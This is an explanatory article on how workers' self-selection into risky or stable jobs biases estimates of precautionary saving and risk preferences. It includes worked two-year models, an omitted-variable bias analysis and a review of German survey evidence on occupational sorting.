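# Self-selection into risky and stable jobs and its effect on estimates of risk preferences

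## What risk aversion, prudence and precautionary saving mean

Self-selection into risky and stable jobs is the tendency of workers to choose occupations according to how much they mind risk. People who dislike uncertainty tend to choose jobs with steady pay, and people who mind it less are more likely to work for themselves. Economists estimate how much people save against bad times by comparing households with risky incomes to households with safe ones. If cautious people have already moved into safe jobs, this comparison mixes the effect of income risk with differences in attitudes to risk, and probably underestimates this saving.

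Suppose two workers each expect to earn €30,000 next year on average. One is a tenured civil servant who will almost certainly receive that amount. The other is a self-employed trader with an even chance of earning €20,000 or €40,000. The trader bears far more income risk, meaning unpredictable variation in future earnings, including the chance of losing the job. If both have saved the same amount, income risk may have no influence on saving. But the trader may also have chosen trading because risk doesn't worry them much, while the civil servant would have saved a great deal in the trader's position. The savings are consistent with both explanations, and telling them apart requires care about what it means to dislike a risk and what it means to prepare for one.

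### Disliking a risk

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, u(c), which measures how well off a person is when spending c. Its slope, u′, is marginal utility, the gain from one more euro. For most people that gain shrinks as spending rises, so the second derivative, u″, is negative. An extra hundred euros, for example, matters more to a poor household than to a rich one.

Shrinking marginal utility is enough to produce risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. The €10,000 the trader might lose is worth more, in utility, than the €10,000 the trader might gain. If the trader's utility is the logarithm of spending, a common choice in economics, a sure income of about €28,300 would be as good as the gamble, so the trader would give up roughly €1,700 a year to avoid the risk.

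Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed the standard measures of this dislike in the 1960s. Absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, governs how people treat gambles over a fixed number of euros. Dividing by u′ removes the arbitrary units of utility. Relative risk aversion multiplies that ratio by c and governs gambles over a fixed share of a person's spending. The usual example is constant relative risk aversion, in which u(c) = c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) and relative risk aversion equals ρ at every level of spending. Logarithmic utility is the case ρ = 1.

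A higher ρ can change which job a person prefers. Someone with ρ = 4 would accept a sure income as low as about €24,200 in place of the trader's gamble. So if the civil service paid €26,000 and trading paid €30,000 on average, the person with logarithmic utility would become a trader and the person with ρ = 4 would join the civil service.

### Preparing for a risk

Risk aversion describes how much someone would pay to avoid a risk, but it does not determine how they behave when the risk is unavoidable. Hayne Leland showed in 1968 that risk aversion alone does not make people save more when their future income starts to fluctuate around an unchanged average. The third derivative of utility, u‴, must also be positive. This means that marginal utility is convex, so it falls more and more slowly as spending rises.

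Miles Kimball named this property prudence in 1990 and supplied a measure for it. Absolute prudence is −u‴/u″, which is the formula for absolute risk aversion with each derivative one order higher, and relative prudence is c times that. With constant relative risk aversion ρ, marginal utility is c^(−ρ), the second derivative is −ρc^(−ρ−1), and the third is ρ(ρ+1)c^(−ρ−2), so relative prudence is ρ + 1. Carroll and Kimball (2006) give the same rule in *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, a survey for an economics dictionary. Logarithmic utility, where ρ = 1, therefore has a relative prudence of 2.

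That link follows from the formula and does not hold for people in general. With quadratic utility, say 100c − c², marginal utility is the straight line 100 − 2c, so a person with these preferences is risk averse but not prudent. A person can also be prudent while enjoying risk. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measure prudence as p = u‴/u′ because Kimball's ratio changes sign for people who seek risk. They start from the identity p = r² − r′, where r is absolute risk aversion and r′ is the rate at which it changes with wealth. Anyone who becomes less averse to a given risk as they get richer has a negative r′ and so must be prudent, whatever the sign of r. In Schneider and Sutter's experiment with 658 German pupils, 70 percent came out as risk averse and 67 percent as prudent.

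Workers presumably choose jobs mostly by their risk aversion and save mostly by their prudence, so how closely the two traits are related matters a good deal for job choice. Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011), in *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions*, found a rank correlation of about 0.26 between risk aversion and prudence in a large representative panel of Dutch adults, and essentially none among 109 university students. Constant relative risk aversion would imply a perfect rank correlation. Noisy answers to lottery questions lower the measured correlation, so the true one is probably higher than 0.26, but it shouldn't be assumed to be perfect.

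### Where would you rather put the gamble?

Few people could say whether their marginal utility is convex, but Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005), in *Putting Risk in its Proper Place*, define prudence by a simple choice. A coin toss will leave you with either a good outcome or a bad one. You must also take a second gamble, with an average payoff of zero, but you can choose whether to face it after the good outcome or after the bad one. A prudent person always chooses to face it after the good outcome.

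In an example with amounts that Noussair and colleagues used, the coin toss pays €90 or €60, and the extra gamble adds or subtracts €20 with equal chances.

| Where the gamble goes | Possible payoffs | Average | Variance | Sure amount of equal value (log utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the €90 | €110 or €70 (one in four each), €60 (one in two) | €75 | 425 | €72.56 |
| After the €60 | €90 (one in two), €80 or €40 (one in four each) | €75 | 425 | €71.35 |

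The two options have the same average and variance, so neither is riskier in the ordinary sense. They differ in whether the gamble follows the €60 or the €90. If it follows the €60, there is a one in four chance of ending up with €40, whereas if it follows the €90, the worst result is €60. With logarithmic utility, the €20 gamble reduces expected utility more than twice as much for someone holding €60 as for someone holding €90. A person with quadratic utility would be indifferent between the two options, despite being risk averse.

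Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger proved that, for people who maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities), always preferring to face the gamble in the better outcome is equivalent to having a utility function whose third derivative is never negative. This preference must hold for every level of wealth, every size of loss and every zero-average gamble, so one answer is evidence of prudence but does not prove it. The definition also makes sense for people who do not maximise expected utility, and it is easy to turn into a question for ordinary participants, as Quiroga and Tanner (2024), in *Revealing risk preferences*, did with survivors of Turkey's 2023 earthquake.

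### From risky income to saving

Precautionary saving is the extra saving a household does because its future income is uncertain. It follows from the same preference as the lottery choice. The trader cannot remove next year's gamble but can save to be richer when it arrives.

Suppose the trader earned €30,000 this year, has logarithmic utility, earns no interest and cares equally about both years. Marginal utility is then 1/c. Counting in thousands of euros, a bit more spending this year is worth 1/30, or 0.033. Next year it will be worth either 1/20 or 1/40, which averages to 0.0375. Because marginal utility is convex, the bad year raises the value of an extra euro by more than the good year lowers it. The trader therefore gains by saving until this year's value equals next year's average, which happens at savings of about €1,600. A trader with ρ = 4 would save about €3,100. With quadratic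 utility, the values for the good and bad years would average out to the value at €30,000, and the trader would save nothing. A civil servant with a certain €30,000 in both years would also save nothing, however prudent.

Carroll and Kimball separate this yearly flow from precautionary wealth, the stock of money that past precautionary saving has built up. They illustrate the difference with workers who earn a fixed wage, face a constant danger of forced retirement, and are impatient enough that without the danger they would run their savings down. These workers save when their wealth is below a target level and spend more than their income when it is above. A trader who reached the target years ago may therefore save nothing this year and still hold a large stock of wealth entirely because of risk. This is one reason many researchers study wealth instead of the yearly saving rate. They generally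 compare it with permanent income, a household's long-run average income excluding temporary ups and downs, because a trader's income in one good year is a poor guide to what that trader normally lives on.

The two workers in the example have equal average pay because most real income risks, above all unemployment, lower expected income as well as making it uncertain. Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, give an example with the quadratic utility above. A consumer has an income of 20 now and an even chance of 20 or nothing next period. This consumer has no prudence and yet saves 5. They call this a weaker, "intertemporal" form of precautionary saving, and show that with such risks prudence affects how much people save but not whether they save. However, the same consumer would also save 5 if next period's income were certain to be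 10, so as to spend 15 in both periods, so the fall in average income accounts for all of the saving.

Ventura and Horioka also describe a case in which a consumer without prudence buys a safe asset in response to a risk that leaves average income unchanged. But the consumer pays for it by selling a claim on the good outcome, and current spending does not fall, so this looks more like insurance than ordinary saving. The usual condition still holds for a household that cannot insure its wages and can only put money aside. But anyone who estimates precautionary saving from a rise in unemployment risk has to separate the two effects, as He, Huang and colleagues (2017) try to do for Chinese state-enterprise workers in *Breaking the “Iron Rice Bowl”*.

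### Where researchers look for risk preferences

Economists cannot observe utility functions directly, so they infer risk preferences from how much people save, how much of their money they put into shares and other risky assets, and which jobs they take. They also offer people choices between lotteries, sometimes for real money, or ask survey questions, such as how willing a person is to take risks in general. A measure from a lottery or survey is called an elicited risk attitude.

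Estimates from these sources differ considerably. Carroll and Kimball report an estimate of relative risk aversion of about 1.4 from a model that Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Jonathan Parker fitted to American households' spending over the life cycle. Answers to hypothetical gambles over lifetime income, in a survey of older Americans, gave a median of 6.3. Under constant relative risk aversion, those figures imply relative prudence of 2.4 and 7.3, which would mean very different amounts of precautionary saving. Carroll and Kimball called the discrepancy unresolved. Part of it may come from the amount of risk assumed in the spending model. They note that the model's shocks may be too large by as much as half, and smaller shocks would raise the estimate of 1.4. Survey questions also don't isolate risk aversion. Schneider and Sutter found that the standard question on willingness to take risks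 correlates with prudence about as strongly as with risk aversion.

Job choice is both evidence of people's preferences and a source of the risk they save against. A very risk-averse person would save more than others in a risky job, and for the same reason is less likely to take one. Risky jobs therefore attract people who save little in response to risk, while those who would save a lot end up in safe jobs, where they don't need to. In the example above, the person with ρ = 4 takes the government post and saves nothing, but would have saved €3,100 as a trader. The economist observes only the €1,600 saved by the less cautious trader, and would observe no difference in saving between the two jobs if that trader were indifferent to risk. For this reason, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005) argued in *Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection* that tests which fail to control for risk aversion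 can systematically understate precautionary saving. This is selection bias, an error that arises because the groups being compared chose their own situation. Its size depends on how strongly people sort and how much their preferences differ.

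## How job choice distorts the estimates, with a worked example

The bias can be large enough to make precautionary saving disappear from the data. A model with two jobs, two kinds of worker and one uncertain year is enough to show how.

### Saving and job choice over two years

A worker lives for two years. First-year pay is Y, with certainty. Second-year pay is Y plus a random amount, ε, which follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a variance of V. The worker earns no interest, cares equally about the two years, and can prepare for the risk only by saving an amount s out of first-year pay.

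Suppose utility is u(c) = −e^(−ac)/a. This function has constant absolute risk aversion, because −u″/u′ equals a at every level of spending. A worker with these preferences would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble whether rich or poor. Absolute prudence also equals a, so a determines both how much the worker dislikes a risk and how strongly they prepare for it.

Marginal utility is e^(−ac). Like the trader in the earlier example, the worker saves until marginal utility this year equals its average next year:

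e^(−a(Y − s)) = E[e^(−a(Y + s + ε))]

For a normal risk, the average of e^(−aε) is e^(a²V/2). The right-hand side is therefore e^(−a(Y + s) + a²V/2), and setting the exponents on the two sides equal gives

s = aV/4

*Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) leads to the same answer. It shows that a small risk to future income reduces current spending by about as much as a certain loss equal to absolute prudence times half the variance. In this model that loss is aV/2, and the approximation is exact. The worker would spread the loss evenly over the two years, so first-year spending falls by aV/4.

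Job choice depends on how much the risk costs the worker. Once the worker has saved aV/4, the two years together are exactly as good as two years of spending Y − aV/4 with no risk at all. So the risk costs the worker as much as a pay cut of aV/4 in each year. Now suppose a second job has a variance that is higher by D and pays p more in both years. The worker takes it only if

p > aD/4

The riskier job would raise a worker's saving by aD/4, which equals the pay premium the worker demands for taking it. The premium itself does not affect saving, because the worker receives it equally in both years and spends it as it comes.

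Caballero (1990), in *Consumption Puzzles and Precautionary Savings*, used these preferences because they lead to exact formulas, while conceding that they allow spending to fall below zero and that wealth has no influence on how people treat risk. Caballero's consumer lives forever, and if changes in income are permanent, their spending rises by aV/2 a year on average, the same as the rise between the first and second years here. But if only 80 percent of a change in income survives from one year to the next, and the interest rate is 4 percent, the rise is about one thirty-sixth as large. The two-year formula therefore fits lasting changes in earnings much better than a single bad year, because a household can spread the loss from one bad year over the rest of its life.

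### Cautious workers and bold workers

Suppose income has a standard deviation of €5,000 in the stable job and €10,000 in the risky job. In thousands of euros, the variances are 25 and 100, so D is 75. The risky job pays €1,000 a year more. Half of the workers are cautious, with a = 0.08 per thousand euros, and half are bold, with a = 0.02. For someone who spends €30,000 a year, these values correspond to a relative risk aversion of 2.4 and 0.6.

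A cautious worker needs a premium of €1,500 (0.08 × 75/4, in thousands of euros) to take the risky job, and so stays in the stable one. A bold worker needs only €375 and takes the risky job.

| | Saving in the stable job | Saving in the risky job | Premium needed for the risky job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious worker | €500 (chosen) | €2,000 | €1,500 |
| Bold worker | €125 | €500 (chosen) | €375 |
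| Average if jobs are assigned at random | €312.50 | €1,250 | |

All of these workers' saving is precautionary, since they would save nothing if their income were certain. But an economist who surveys them will find that workers in each job save €500, and may well conclude that income risk has no effect on saving. If the state had assigned half of each type to each job, the average worker would save €312.50 in the stable job and €1,250 in the risky one. The €937.50 difference is the effect of the extra risk on the average worker's saving.

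Job choice also reduces actual precautionary saving. Workers would save €781.25 on average if jobs were assigned randomly, but they save €500 when they choose their jobs, because the people who mind risk most have avoided it. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln concluded from German data that self-selection significantly reduces total precautionary wealth. A low estimate of precautionary saving can therefore be partly right, because sorting has reduced the total, but still be a poor guide to what would happen if everyone's income became riskier.

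The observed gap is zero because the cautious workers are four times as risk averse as the bold ones and the risky job has four times the variance of the stable one. With other numbers, the gap can be positive or negative. The next table changes only the risk aversion of the cautious workers, who always stay in the stable job.

| Cautious workers' a | Their saving in the stable job | Bold workers' saving in the risky job | Observed gap | Gap with random assignment |
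|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | €375 | €500 | €125 | €750 |
| 0.08 | €500 | €500 | €0 | €937.50 |
| 0.12 | €750 | €500 | −€250 | €1,312.50 |

In the last row, people in the stable job save more than people in the risky one, although risk raises everyone's saving. The naive comparison has the wrong sign whenever the ratio of the two groups' risk aversion exceeds the ratio of the two jobs' variances. The last row also has the largest true effect, so as the groups differ more, the true effect grows and the naive comparison captures less of it.

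Real workers don't sort this neatly, because civil-service posts are limited and many people follow their parents into a job or take whatever is available nearby. If three quarters of each type were in the job that suits them and one quarter in the other, average saving would be €406.25 in the stable job and €875 in the risky one. The observed gap would then be €468.75, half the true one.

The example also assumes that risk aversion and prudence are the same trait, which makes the bias about as strong as it can be for a given amount of sorting. If people choose jobs by risk aversion but save according to prudence, the bias depends on how strongly the two traits are correlated, and Noussair and colleagues found only a weak correlation.

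In *Risky Income, Life Cycle Consumption, and Precautionary Savings*, Skinner (1988) calculated from measures of income uncertainty that precautionary saving could make up as much as 56 percent of all life-cycle saving. But saving patterns across occupational groups in an American survey of household spending contradicted the model's prediction. Skinner attributed this to people choosing jobs according to their risk preferences, although the comparison would look the same if people saved little against risk.

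### The omitted-variable formula

Most researchers use a regression with many households instead of comparing two groups. Suppose that the wealth of household i really follows

wealth = α + β × (income risk) + γ × (risk aversion) + other influences

where β is the effect of income risk on wealth and γ is the difference that risk aversion makes among households facing the same risk. A researcher who has no measure of risk aversion leaves that term out. The coefficient on income risk will then be, on average,

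β + γδ

where δ is the slope from a regression of risk aversion on income risk. In other words, δ is the amount by which average risk aversion changes as one moves to riskier jobs. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the general version of this result, in which the bias is the product of the two coefficients. It disappears if either of them is zero, so sorting does no harm if risk aversion has no effect on wealth, and neither do differences in risk aversion if people don't sort.

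In the example, which uses saving in place of wealth, β is €12.50 per unit of variance. Averaged over the two jobs, saving rises by €156.25 for each 0.01 increase in risk aversion, a, so γ is €15,625. Average risk aversion is 0.06 lower in the risky job than in the stable one, and the variance is 75 units higher, so δ is −0.0008. Multiplying γ by δ gives −€12.50, which cancels β.

The formula allows four outcomes when β is positive:

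- If γδ is positive, the regression overstates precautionary saving.
- If γδ is negative but smaller in size than β, the estimate is too small but has the right sign.
- If γδ equals −β, the researcher finds nothing.
- If γδ is negative and larger in size than β, risk appears to reduce wealth.

Everything therefore depends on the signs and sizes of γ and δ.

δ is probably negative. Pollmann (2011), in *Risk preferences and occupational sorting*, combined a German household survey with administrative wage records and found that more risk-averse people work in occupations where wages vary less. Hochmuth, Merz and Prettenthaler (2025), in *Heterogeneous Risk Preferences, Entrepreneurship, and Wealth*, estimated from the same survey that a one-point increase in self-reported risk tolerance raises the probability that a worker moves into self-employment by 10 percent. Neither result gives the size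 of δ in any particular wealth regression, because that depends on how the researcher measures income risk and which other controls the regression includes.

The sign of γ is less certain. In the two-year model it must be positive, because saving is aV/4. But the model leaves out interest, and under constant relative risk aversion a high ρ also means a strong dislike of uneven spending over time. When interest gives people a reason to save, someone with a high ρ is less willing to cut spending now to have more later, and so may end up with less wealth than someone with a lower ρ, despite a stronger precautionary motive.

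Bartzsch (2006), in *Precautionary saving and income uncertainty in Germany*, found that more risk-averse households held less wealth (a negative γ). Bartzsch regressed the wealth of German households in 2002 on measures of how much their incomes had fluctuated since 1998, with and without a survey measure of risk aversion as a control. Precautionary saving accounted for about 20 percent of net financial wealth with the control and about two percentage points more without it. The bias from omitting risk aversion was small, and it was positive because γ and δ were both negative. Bartzsch presented the negative γ as contradicting Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, whose argument relies on more risk-averse people holding more wealth at the same level of risk.

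The result shows that the direction of the bias is an empirical question, but it is weaker evidence against sorting than it first appears. Bartzsch excluded households whose main earner was self-employed, since they save differently because they are outside the compulsory pension system. This is sensible, but it removes the people who have probably sorted most strongly. The measure of risk aversion also covered only financial matters. People who avoid financial risk tend to own fewer shares, and years of lower returns could leave them with less wealth even if they saved just as carefully. γ would then be negative for a reason that has little to do with the precautionary motive.

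Wealth may also influence which job people take. Constant absolute risk aversion rules this out, but a person with a large inheritance can probably start a business more easily than a person with nothing. Hochmuth and colleagues built a model in which wealth, entrepreneurial ability and risk aversion together determine who becomes self-employed. Rich people moving into risky jobs would make precautionary saving look larger than it is, whereas sorting on risk aversion makes it look smaller in the example.

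*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes that many researchers reason informally about the signs of the two terms. The signs alone do not show whether the bias matters. Cinelli and Hazlett's 2020 method lets a researcher calculate how much of the unexplained variation in job risk, and in wealth, the missing trait would have to account for to overturn a result.

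### Why wage premiums behave differently

Economists who infer risk preferences from job choice reason that if risky jobs pay more on average, the size of the premium should indicate how much workers dislike the risk. They usually first predict each worker's wage from schooling and age, and treat the remaining variation within an occupation or type of education as its risk. They then test whether average wages are higher where that variation is larger. Hartog (2009), in *A Risk Augmented Mincer Earnings Equation?*, reviewed close to twenty such studies and found that they generally report a premium. Most of the estimates imply that a 10 percent increase in measured risk goes with wages 1 to 2 percent higher.

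People choose these jobs too, so we might expect the same bias. Bas Jacobs, Joop Hartog and Wim Vijverberg studied this in 2009 with a model in which workers choose between a safe job with a fixed wage and a risky job with an uncertain one. If all workers are alike, the risky job must pay aV/2 more on average, so a researcher can recover a by dividing the wage gap by half the variance. (The two-year worker above receives the same total in two payments of aV/4.) They then let workers differ in one respect at a time.

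If workers differ only in risk aversion, the estimate has no bias. The premium must be just high enough to attract the marginal worker, the last one employers need, and everyone else in the job receives the same premium. Dividing the wage gap by half the variance therefore gives the marginal worker's risk aversion, even if the others are much less risk-averse.

In the earlier example, the premium is €1,000 and the difference in variance is 75. The two-year rule, p = aD/4, then gives a = 0.053, the risk aversion of someone indifferent between the two jobs. The economist studying wages thus finds a sensible, positive number in the same population where the economist studying savings finds nothing. This happens because an employer pays the same wage whoever fills the job, while each household decides how much to save. Replacing a bold worker with an even bolder one would leave the premium unchanged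 but reduce average saving in the risky job.

The estimate is unbiased only for the marginal worker, who may differ from the average one. If there were few enough risky jobs for bold workers to fill them all, a premium just above €375 would be enough, and the estimate of a would be 0.02. If employers also had to recruit some cautious workers, the premium would have to exceed €1,500, and the estimate would be 0.08, even though the population is the same. We therefore can't infer from a wage premium how much the average household would save if its income became riskier.

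**Personal risk.** Some people face less risk than others in the same job, perhaps because they have loyal customers or a skill that is always in demand. If workers differ only in this respect, those with low personal risk enter the risky job, and the variance observed among them is lower than the marginal worker's. The premium must compensate the marginal worker, so the estimate of risk aversion is too high. Suppose everyone has a = 0.04 and the marginal worker faces a variance of 100. The premium is then €2,000. If the average variance among entrants is only 50, the researcher divides the premium (2, in thousands of euros) by half that variance (25) and gets 0.08, twice the true value.

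This kind of sorting can also distort a study of saving if the researcher assumes that everyone in an occupation faces the same risk. Self-employed people who know that their income is fairly secure have little reason to save as a precaution, and the researcher could easily mistake their low saving for a lack of prudence.

Suppose some workers would earn more than others in the risky job, and they know it but the researcher does not. The more able workers enter, which raises the average wage in that job, so the observed wage gap overstates the reward for bearing risk. Differences in ability among them also add to the spread of wages, so the observed variance overstates the risk. The estimate divides one overstated number by another, so it can be too high or too low. Jacobs, Hartog and Vijverberg simulated the model and found errors in both directions for plausible values, although they judged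 underestimation more likely. That judgement depends on their model of job choice being roughly right.

Workers can select jobs based on ability only if they know how well they would do, and there is some doubt that they do. Hartog and Vijverberg (2006), in *On Compensation for Risk Aversion and Skewness Affection in Wages*, cite a study of first-year university students who knew the average starting salaries for different degrees fairly well but could hardly predict their own. The correlation between their predicted and actual salaries was 0.06. If beginners know this little about their own prospects, much of the spread in wages is risk from their point of view, and the bias from ability should be modest.

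When workers differ in both risk aversion and personal risk, whether someone enters the risky job depends on the product of the two traits. A very cautious person with a secure clientele may enter while a bolder person with erratic prospects stays out. Workers at the margin then differ in risk aversion, so the premium no longer measures the risk aversion of a single marginal worker, and bias becomes harder to define.

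People also leave jobs that go badly. Hartog notes that workers who fail in an occupation often try another, so the people a survey finds there have had better luck than those who once entered it. When pay and risk are measured by occupation, average pay therefore looks too high and risk too low, and the estimated premium is too large. Some later studies measure risk by type of education, because people cannot leave a degree once they have finished it. Studies of wealth probably have a similar problem, since the self-employed people in a survey are those whose businesses have survived, and some of their wealth may come from success rather than caution.

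### Rare losses and sorting on prudence

A normal distribution is symmetric, but many of the risks workers worry about are lopsided. Losing a job is a large and fairly rare loss, while a surgeon or an actor may have a small chance of very high earnings. Variance does not capture this difference, which matters for both saving and job choice.

Caballero compared a normally distributed risk with a lopsided risk of the same variance, which combined a 10 percent chance of a large loss with a 90 percent chance of a small gain. With relative risk aversion of 9 and yearly uncertainty of 10 percent of income, average spending growth rose from 4.5 percent under the normal risk to about 8.5 percent under the lopsided one, because the consumer saved far more at the start. With relative risk aversion of 1, the lopsided risk made little difference. A regression that measures income risk by variance alone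 would treat the two risks as identical.

Workers seem to care about this asymmetry when they choose jobs. In the model that Hartog uses, the premium for a risky job is approximately

½ × r × (variance) − ⅙ × r × q × (skewness)

where r is absolute risk aversion and q is absolute prudence. Skewness here means the average cubed deviation from average pay. It is positive when a job offers a small chance of a very large income and negative when it carries a small chance of a large loss. Labour economists call q "skewness affection", apparently having arrived at it separately from the research on saving. The studies that Hartog reviewed mostly find that wages are lower where skewness is positive, although this effect is smaller than the effect of variance, and 4 of 19 estimates in one group of studies have the wrong sign.

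If this is right, people choose jobs partly by their prudence as well as by their risk aversion. A prudent worker would be especially concerned about the chance of a disastrous year and would prefer jobs that rule one out, such as a tenured post. The bias in savings studies can then arise even if risk aversion and prudence are only loosely related, so the low correlation between them is less reassuring than it seemed.

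### When the job changes the worker

A job may also change how its holder feels about risk, though the example so far has treated risk aversion as fixed before anyone looks for work. *Entry into self-employment and individuals’ risk-taking propensities* uses the same German survey as Bartzsch and allows for influence in both directions. It found that people who are more willing to take risks are more likely to become self-employed, and that willingness to take risks increases substantially after people become self-employed.

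Suppose that all workers start with a = 0.05 and the state assigns their jobs at random. Those in the risky job get used to uncertainty, and their a falls to 0.02. Those in the stable job come to value security more, and their a rises to 0.08. A survey taken after these changes, but before the second year's income is known, would show bold workers in the risky job, cautious workers in the stable job, and savings of €500 in both, just as when workers chose their own jobs. A researcher could not tell from the survey data whether workers chose jobs that suited their risk preferences or their jobs changed those preferences.

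The right answer differs between the two cases, however. When workers have chosen their jobs, the zero gap is an error, and holding risk aversion constant would correct it. When the job has changed the workers' risk aversion, the zero gap correctly describes what happens to saving when someone moves into the risky job and adapts to it. Controlling for their risk aversion after the change would instead measure how much a person would save against the extra risk if their attitude stayed the same, which is also worth knowing but isn't the effect of the job.

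It therefore matters when a survey measures attitudes. Bartzsch used risk attitudes measured in 2004 to explain wealth in 2002, on the grounds that other research had found risk preferences to be stable and partly passed on from parents to children. If attitudes do shift with the job, a measure taken years after the choice exaggerates how strongly people sorted into jobs at the start, and δ in the omitted-variable formula is partly a result of the risk whose effect the researcher is estimating.

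## Survey evidence on who takes risky jobs

Economists have mainly used household surveys to measure how strongly workers sort into jobs by risk attitude, comparing people's elicited attitudes with the riskiness of their jobs. People who describe themselves as cautious usually hold safer jobs, but among ordinary employees the link is so weak that it would barely affect the results of a study of saving. The link is stronger for people who leave a regular job to work for themselves, and the evidence on the public sector is mixed.

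### Pay differences within an occupation

Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-sectional Earnings Risk and Occupational Sorting*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey also used for several of the German results above. In 2004 its interviewers first asked people whether they were generally prepared to take risks or tried to avoid them, on a scale from 0 ("completely unwilling to take risks") to 10 ("fully prepared to take risks"). Dohmen and other colleagues had already checked the question on a separate sample of 450 adults, who also chose between lotteries for real money. People who rated themselves higher tended to take more risk in the lotteries.

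Bonin and colleagues measured the riskiness of jobs using data on men aged 25 to 55 who worked full-time. They predicted each man's monthly pay from his schooling, experience, years with his employer, region, sector and occupation, then calculated the standard deviation of the unexplained part of pay in each of 28 broad occupations. The more pay varies among men with the same training and seniority, the less a newcomer to the occupation knows about what he will end up earning. The standard deviations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 in logarithms of pay. At 0.3, a man one standard deviation below his predicted pay earns about 26 percent less than predicted.

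The pattern in occupation averages looks stronger when occupations are defined broadly. Across 28 occupations, a one-point higher average score on the risk question was associated with a standard deviation about 0.05 higher, and differences in average attitudes accounted for 22 percent of the variation in risk. Across 102 narrower occupations, the slope was 0.035 and the share was 6 percent.

For individual men the link almost disappears. Each extra point on the risk scale went with an increase of only 0.001 in the standard deviation of the man's occupation. A man fully prepared to take risks would work, on average, in an occupation with a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.30 for a man completely unwilling to take them. An extra year of schooling made four times as much difference as an extra point on the scale. Among 4,094 men, attitudes explained 0.4 percent of the variation in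 job risk, a correlation of about 0.06.

The two results are consistent if only about 2 percent of the variation in men's attitudes lies between occupations and the rest within them. Every broad occupation has nearly the same mix of cautious and bold men, and the small differences in the mix correlate with how risky the occupations are.

The link is weak partly because the answers are noisy. When researchers asked the same people the question twice, six weeks apart, the two answers had a correlation of only about 0.6. Correcting for this raises the correlation between attitude and job risk from 0.06 to about 0.08. In the two-job example, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that 54 percent of each type of worker held the job that suited them. The observed gap in saving would be €862.50 instead of the true €937.50, an error of 8 percent. The correlation with the risk each man actually faces could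 be higher, since an average for a broad occupation hides differences between the jobs within it. But it would have to be several times higher to make precautionary saving disappear from the data.

Bonin and colleagues also modeled separate groups of men, ranking occupations from safest to riskiest and estimating how a man's attitude toward risk shifts his place in the ranking. The coefficients have no simple unit, but they can be usefully compared across groups.

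| Men included | Number | Coefficient on willingness to take risks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,605 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Up to 15 years of experience | 805 | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| 16 to 28 years | 1,936 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| More than 28 years | 864 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Public sector | 812 | −0.002 | 0.018 |
| Private sector | 2,789 | 0.035 | 0.008 |

Bonin and colleagues detect no link among the least experienced men, the most experienced men or public employees. They suggest that beginners need time to find a job that suits them, and that public-sector pay varies too little for attitudes to matter. They also argue that jobs do not shape attitudes, because if they did, the link should be strongest among men who have worked longest. The standard errors are too large to support much of this, since the estimates for the least and most experienced groups are compatible with both zero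 and the 0.033 found in the middle group.

The other checks changed the result less. The link was similar in the east and west of Germany, slightly weaker for women, and stronger when the sample included the self-employed, whom Bonin and colleagues had left out because their earnings are hard to compare with wages. In the published version, Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues (2007) ask only how far attitudes and occupational risk are "correlated", which fairly describes what the data can show.

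The measure of job risk is based on unexplained pay differences, which also reflect talent, and it leaves out unemployment because it covers only men in work. Schneider and Sutter found that the attitude question doesn't separate risk aversion from prudence, so we can't tell from the surveys which of the two influences people's choice of job.

### Better measures of job risk

A survey of a few thousand men gives only a rough estimate of the spread of pay in each occupation. *Robust Estimation of Wage Dispersion with Censored Data* (Pollmann, Dohmen and Palm, 2012) instead uses 168,863 wage records from the German social insurance system, enough to distinguish 130 occupations. Employers face severe penalties for misreporting these wages, so the records contain few errors. But wages are recorded only up to the ceiling for social insurance contributions, €61,800 a year in 2004. About a tenth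 of the men earned more than that, as did more than half of graduates aged 45 to 54. An ordinary standard deviation of these recorded wages would therefore make well-paid occupations look safer than they are.

Pollmann and colleagues avoided most of this problem by estimating percentiles of pay. The 10th percentile stays the same however much people above the ceiling earn. For each occupation they estimated the 10th and 90th percentiles, holding schooling, experience and years with the employer constant, and used the gap between them to measure risk. They then matched these gaps to about 2,800 West German men in the household survey.

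The link was again positive and very small. Scoring one point higher on the 2004 risk question was associated with a gap 0.003 wider in log pay. Averaging up to four of each man's answers from 2004 to 2009 raised the figure to 0.005, as we would expect if single answers are noisy. The averaged answers explained 0.4 percent of the variation in occupational risk, the same share as in the earlier study, so the size of the link stayed about the same with better wage data.

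The sample excluded the self-employed, and also tenured civil servants, whom the wage records do not cover. Researchers most often compare these two groups when they look for precautionary saving, so the weak link among other employees is little evidence about them. Pollmann and colleagues add that cognitive ability could explain the correlation, because able people tend to be less risk averse and may also prefer occupations where pay varies with performance.

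Both studies measure how much pay differs between people at one date. But a household saves against changes in its own income over time, and Caballero's calculations showed how much it matters whether such changes last. Findeisen (2010) separated lasting changes from temporary ones in a preliminary draft, *Occupational Choice, Income Risk and Preference Heterogeneity*. Findeisen followed 1,838 West German men for at least 15 years each and counted unemployment benefits as income, so the measure included the risk of losing a job.

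The method compares a man's unexplained income in two years. A permanent change stays in his income, so permanent changes accumulate as the two years move further apart. A temporary change, such as a bonus or a few months of illness, affects only the year in which it happens. The variance of the difference between two years that are n years apart is therefore

n × (variance of permanent changes) + 2 × (variance of temporary changes)

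The part that grows with n gives the permanent risk, and the part that does not gives the temporary risk.

On average, temporary risk was about 13 times as large as permanent risk, although the measure of temporary risk also includes errors in reported income. Occupations rank differently on the two kinds of risk. University and school teachers had almost no temporary risk but were among the occupations with the most permanent risk, perhaps because an academic career depends on a few decisions such as tenure.

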